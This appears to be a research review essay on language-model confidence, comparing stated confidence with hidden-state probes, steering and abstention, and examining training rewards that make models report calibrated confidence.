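In these experiments, a model stands by an answer by writing "A" instead of "B". The user is fictitious, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the model or anyone else. The prompt also has almost the same text as the request for a rating. The choice may therefore be a second confidence rating on a two-point scale. The decision-truth gap would then show that two ratings of the same answer agree with each other more than they agree with the facts. Steering and probing can't rule this out, because a state that influences one rating would presumably influence the other. A stronger test would give abstention a consequence, for instance by letting a model use part of a limited budget to look up the answers it doubts.

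The wording of the prompt changes how often models abstain. The standard prompt included a false warning that some questions had no correct option, along with advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72.2% to 34.6% and Gemma 4's from 15.3% to 3.3%. The gap for ratings in words remained, with a median of 0.16, and was larger than the gap for token probabilities in all eight cases. Its size changed, however, growing from 0.26 to 0.41 for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA and shrinking from 0.12 to 0.04 for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro.

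Stated confidence also depends on whether the model is asked for it in words or as a number. On SimpleQA, the rank correlation between a model's ratings in words and its numerical ratings was between 0.36 and 0.51, and for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro it was only 0.03. Ratings in words predicted abstention better for the two Gemma models, while numerical ratings predicted it better for GPT-4o and Qwen. If both kinds of rating simply reflected one internal readiness to stand by an answer, they should agree more closely.

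### A rich evaluation that is often wrong

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues concluded from their experiments on Gemma 3 that stated confidence reflects a rich evaluation of answer quality, beyond what token probabilities capture. The later paper also finds that stated confidence has a large component that token probabilities don't capture, but that this component barely predicts correctness.

The two results are compatible if "rich" describes what goes into the evaluation rather than how accurate it is. A model might rate an answer higher because the name is familiar or because it fits the kind of thing the question asks for. Such cues would affect the rating and the decision to abstain without appearing in the token probabilities, and they would often favour a plausible wrong answer. This mistake is easy to make in SimpleQA, where each question had one wrong option written to resemble the right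 answer. The models chose that option in 76% to 84% of their errors.

In this explanation, the model evaluates its finished answer, partly on misleading grounds, and uses the result both to rate its confidence and to decide whether to abstain, so it doesn't need a separate readiness to commit. This is a version of the noisy estimate that Kumaran set out to exclude, in which the confidence report and the decision share the same errors. The data also fit Kumaran's own interpretation, that training has taught models a form of caution only loosely connected to the truth. To distinguish the two, researchers could give a model misleading reasons to think an answer is right, and in another condition change only the penalty for a mistake. The misleading reasons should affect both an estimate of correctness and readiness to stand by an answer, but the penalty should affect only readiness.

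## The gap between hidden-state and stated confidence

A probe of a model's hidden states often gives a better confidence score than the model's own report. One explanation is that the hidden states contain information about correctness that is missing from the report. Another is that the report contains the same information on a distorted scale, so the stated confidence is, for example, 90% when 70% would be accurate.

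Rescaling a report can correct its calibration but not its AUROC, so a higher AUROC for the probe suggests that the report lacks information the probe has. But equal AUROCs don't prove that two scores contain the same information, because the scores may be wrong about different answers. If a probe and a report each have an AUROC of 0.76, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, adding the two scores would raise the AUROC to 0.84.

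The idea that models carry information about their own correctness goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes could detect errors. A probe trained on one of their ten datasets usually did better than chance on the others, but in most cases little or no better than the model's output probabilities.

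### Forecasts in the right order

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* examines Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict real events from news articles. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each forecast would turn out right, and compared the probes' predictions with the probability the model stated. They repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
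|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The gap in the Eternis model comes mostly from the scale of its stated probabilities, which were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Lowering the probabilities above 0.5 to match the observed rates would remove much of the error.

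Another test suggests that the probe and the report respond to much of the same evidence. The researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, or added a misleading one, and measured how much each score changed. The changes in the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 and were in the same direction 84% of the time.

The probe's good calibration also depended on its design. The researchers tried every layer, several positions and three ways of combining hidden states across tokens. One type of probe separated right from wrong forecasts as well as the one they chose, but was persistently overconfident. A probe can therefore be miscalibrated in the same way as the model's stated confidence, even when another probe of the same model is well calibrated.

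The two GLM models also show a gap in discrimination. Some of it could come from responses whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or the probability. With those responses removed, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher than that of stated confidence for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 0.055 higher, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a similar gap in five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. After the models had answered, the best probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic, and its ECE was lower by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively. The near-tie in the Eternis model therefore does not hold generally.

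### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the gap. Miao and Ungar had Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after they grouped similar accuracies. On test questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance.

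Miao and Ungar used a different prompt to ask the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. A probe trained to predict this rating explained up to 85% of its variance. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to express it in its stated confidence.

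However, the angle between two probes doesn't show whether they read the same information. Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of one number, in its first and second coordinates. If one probe reads only the first coordinate and another reads only the second, the probes are at right angles but always give the same output. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found the two sets nearly as far apart as random ones, but a signal copied across many coordinates could produce that result too. A more direct test would compare the two probes' outputs on the same questions.

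Even probes for the same property can point in different directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained correctness probes on seven datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal, although this is a much looser standard than Miao and Ungar's 0.04. Only closely related datasets, such as two collections of trivia questions, gave similar directions. A large angle between a correctness probe and a confidence probe is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the two separately.

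Miao and Ungar's other measure of direction gives a different result. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and did the same for low and high accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the two directions partly agreed, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating and an answer together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

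They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. But in their joint prompt, they ask for the rating before the solution, and they take the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from something in the prompt. Asking for the two separately is still useful in practice, because steering the model's confidence under the joint prompt also lowered its accuracy.

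### What ratings and hedges convey

A model's stated confidence can lose information because the model gives nearly the same rating every time. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models' ratings of their own answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the answers' token probabilities. On eight classification tasks, the correlation across individual answers averaged 0.135, so either score explained less than 2% of the variance in the other.

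The researchers attribute much of this weak agreement to scores that bunch together near the top of the scale. Larger base models tended to give more varied ratings, which agreed better with their token probabilities. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation than base models (0.172 vs. 0.118), but their ratings were worse calibrated (ECE of 0.287 vs. 0.191). Prompts that praised or criticised the model could raise its ratings without making them agree better with its probabilities.

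Using only a few confidence values can be fine, as long as they separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. But if a model reports 9 or 10 almost every time, its scores vary too little for later rescaling to help much.

Another problem with hedges such as "probably" and "I think" is that their meaning changes between tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed that a model might use hedges differently from people but consistently. They sampled extra responses to each question and defined the model's confidence in a sentence as the share of those responses that didn't contradict it. They took a hedge's meaning to be the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

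Across 13 models and 11 datasets, these meanings predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For most models, the same hedge went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. To turn "probably" into a number, a reader would therefore need to know how accurate the model is on that kind of question.

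The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but for some models this was largely because Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as one of the categories. Without that category, the average correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. In many models, the most dependable signal is whether the model hedges at all. Liu and Cohan measured confidence by agreement between samples, so their results concern how well words express a model's consistency, which can differ from its accuracy.

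### What a good probe shows

Comparing a probe with a model's stated confidence favors the probe, because it is trained on thousands of answers that researchers have marked right or wrong. The model has no such labels when it states its confidence. A fairer comparison uses the same labels to rescale the stated confidence.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares a hidden-state probe with stated confidence on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to report calibrated confidence. After rescaling, the model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with 0.143. The probe was still better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

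A probe may also succeed by recognising hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 30% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only difficulty, and reports 0.9 or 0.3, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. Such a probe is good enough for deciding which answers to check, but it uses no information about the answers themselves, so its success doesn't show that the model has evaluated them.

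Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the hidden state before the model answers, so it can only predict how often the model will succeed on a question. In the Eternis model, too, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the probe late in the response.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. On synthetic logic puzzles, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. This test used responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. On 1,164 further questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe.

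When one response to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain this, since both responses answered the same question. But the figure comes from only 73 pairs, so it is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore visible in the text.

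A probe meant to predict whether an answer is correct can easily end up reading the answer instead. Kirin's earlier versions of the study used the text up to the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but a later audit of 1,557 responses found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. Other probes can score well by detecting the next word or a later decision to abstain.

If a model had one general estimate of its own correctness, a probe trained on one topic should find it on another. Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred between sets of trivia questions but not from trivia to biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six kinds of task at once also did not work well on the seventh. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports large drops in performance even between similar question-answering tasks.

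But probes sometimes transfer well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a probe trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), transfer depended on the model. On new datasets, Llama's probes kept 81% of their accuracy advantage over always guessing the more common label, while Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse on average than that constant guess.

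A probe may transfer poorly even if the model has a general estimate of correctness, because the probe may rely on stronger cues that are specific to its training data. But even a well-calibrated probe shows only that someone with labelled examples can extract information about correctness, not that the model has formed a belief about its answer.

### Steering the report towards the probe

To close the gap, Miao and Ungar used the probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly. They then looked up how strongly they had to steer the model for it to state that confidence on average, and steered it by that amount while it gave its rating. They averaged 50 ratings per question and compared the result with the model's accuracy over 50 separate attempts.

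On competition mathematics, steering lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that the models can express graded confidence, so a limited range of possible reports does not explain their miscalibration.

But the steered report only restates the probe's estimate. The same procedure could make the model report any number, including one unrelated to its answer, so the experiment can't show that the unsteered model had an accurate estimate and failed to use it. The gap could just as well arise because the model bases its report on other cues, or because some components inflate the stated confidence, as Zhao and colleagues found in smaller models.

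The direction that controls stated confidence is more general than most correctness probes. A steering vector built only from mathematics questions moved Llama's average stated confidence on MMLU, which covers many subjects, from 3.6% at the strongest negative setting to 76.2% at the strongest positive one. The vector raises or lowers stated confidence whatever the topic, while the evidence for a right answer seems to differ between topics.

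### A reward for honest confidence

If a model reports badly because its training never rewarded honest reports, changing the reward should help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and a confidence q. Its reward was:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

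p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes any difference between q and p, so the model does best by reporting q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 gives an average score of 0.36, reporting 0.9 gives 0.27, and reporting 1 gives 0.20. An honest report gives an average score of p², which is larger for more probable answers, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

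Some scoring rules reward honesty but lack the second property. Suppose the reward used the log loss instead of the Brier score. An honest report of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, which earns 0. The log loss has no upper limit, so its penalty can outweigh the point for a right answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably bounded rule avoids this problem.

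They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table compares this model with a version trained only for accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
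| Stated, trained only for accuracy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe of that model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge its answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Token probability of its answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated, trained with the combined reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for accuracy was right 63.0% of the time on HotpotQA. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what reporting 100% confidence in every answer would give. The model trained with the combined reward was almost as accurate, at 62.1%, but its stated confidence was informative and separated right from wrong answers better than the linear probe did.

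Stated confidence is therefore not necessarily worse than a probe. But the comparison doesn't show that the trained model's report drew on information the original model already had. The probe read one hidden state of the model trained only for accuracy, while the other model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Writing that analysis may have produced new information.

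### Did training change the scale or the information?

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with an equivalent reward. The model earned 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is its stated confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403, while accuracy rose slightly from 0.345 to 0.358. Average overconfidence therefore fell from 0.523 to 0.045.

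Guo and colleagues also report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The 0.383 can't describe the same set of answers as the overconfidence of 0.523, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The fall in overconfidence is more dependable because it follows directly from the averages.

A model could achieve low calibration error by reporting about 36% for every answer. That constant report would have a Brier score of 0.230, compared with 0.166 for the trained model. Training also raised the correlation between the model's stated confidence and how often it answered a question correctly from 0.18 to 0.52. Shifting and stretching the confidence scale would not have changed that correlation. In a separate evaluation, temperature scaling of the original reports lowered ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, while training lowered it to 0.036.

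The researchers then asked whether training had created a new signal or given the model better access to an existing one. They compared hidden states before and after training, using a measure that equals 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry. At the position of the confidence number, the measure stayed close to 1 in every layer. Training also changed the predicted text mainly at that number and had little effect on the reasoning before it. They concluded that training had sharpened an existing structure.

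This is plausible but not conclusive. Measures of overall geometry mostly reflect the largest differences between hidden states, so a small new signal might hardly change them. The patching experiment suggests that the confidence depends on many positions. Replacing the hidden state at the number itself did almost nothing, but replacing states at random points in the reasoning often changed the reported confidence.

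### Training on repeated attempts

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train a model to state in one response the confidence that researchers could otherwise measure only by sampling it many times. Cacioli preregistered the study, fixing the method and success criteria before seeing the evaluation results. The model, Gemma 3 4B, almost always reported the highest confidence, and its reports had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe of its hidden states reached 0.837, so the reports had much room to improve.

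Gemma answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer together with that target. Cacioli calls the count "self-consistency", but computing it requires the answer key, and a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5% despite being perfectly consistent. The target is therefore closer to a correctness label than to a measure of agreement, and training on it taught Gemma which questions it could answer.

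The preregistered version failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of them had high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to report low confidence. The failure came from the choice of training data, so it isn't evidence about what the hidden states contain.

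Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. This time AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so practice at writing confidence numbers couldn't explain the gain. Because Cacioli devised this version after seeing the first one fail, the result is exploratory and needs replication.

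The successful model reported only two values, 5% and 95%, about equally often. This may not reflect discrete internal states, because 85% of the training questions had targets of exactly 5% or 95%. Answers reported at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. ECE is therefore about 0.18, but relabelling the two values as 77% and 22% would remove it on those questions. Relabelling could hardly help the original model, because its reports carried so little information.

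### Confidence before and after the answer

A confidence report may also omit information because the model gives it too early. Kale asked models for their chance of success before they answered, and afterwards for the chance that their answer was right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses the same two stages. Its first prompt tells the model not to solve the problem. Its second shows the model its own answer and tells it not to try again, so any improvement in the second estimate should come mainly from having an answer to evaluate.

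The improvement after answering was largest in mathematics. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, average AUROC rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards, and ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The five open models improved much less, with AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62. On logic questions, however, the two closed models had a better AUROC before answering than afterwards.

In forecasting, reasoning hardly changed which questions the model was more confident about. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* forced a larger Eternis model to answer without reasoning. Its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the prompt contains the right news article, and the model can assess that before it starts to write. Working through a calculation gives it more new information.

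In Kale's tests, estimating confidence after the answer took 2.2 to 2.5 times the computing resources of estimating it before. Kale therefore trained predictors to read the hidden state before the answer and reproduce the output of a probe that reads it afterwards. The table shows the predictors' AUROC, averaged over the five open models.

| Questions | Ordinary probe before answering | Distilled predictor before answering | Probe after answering |
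|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictors recovered between half and three quarters of the difference between the two probes. They worked on new datasets of the same kind, but did much worse when Kale moved them from factual questions to mathematics. Kale also found that they needed fewer examples than ordinary probes, although the probe they were distilled from had used the full training set.

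The distilled predictor does better than the ordinary probe because it has better training targets, since both read hidden states from the same moment. It learns from the later probe's estimates, which can be values such as 0.2 or 0.7, whereas a label of "right" or "wrong" is a noisy guide to how likely the model was to succeed. The ordinary probe therefore missed information that was already available before the answer, and some of the apparent growth in information during answering reflects how well each probe was trained.
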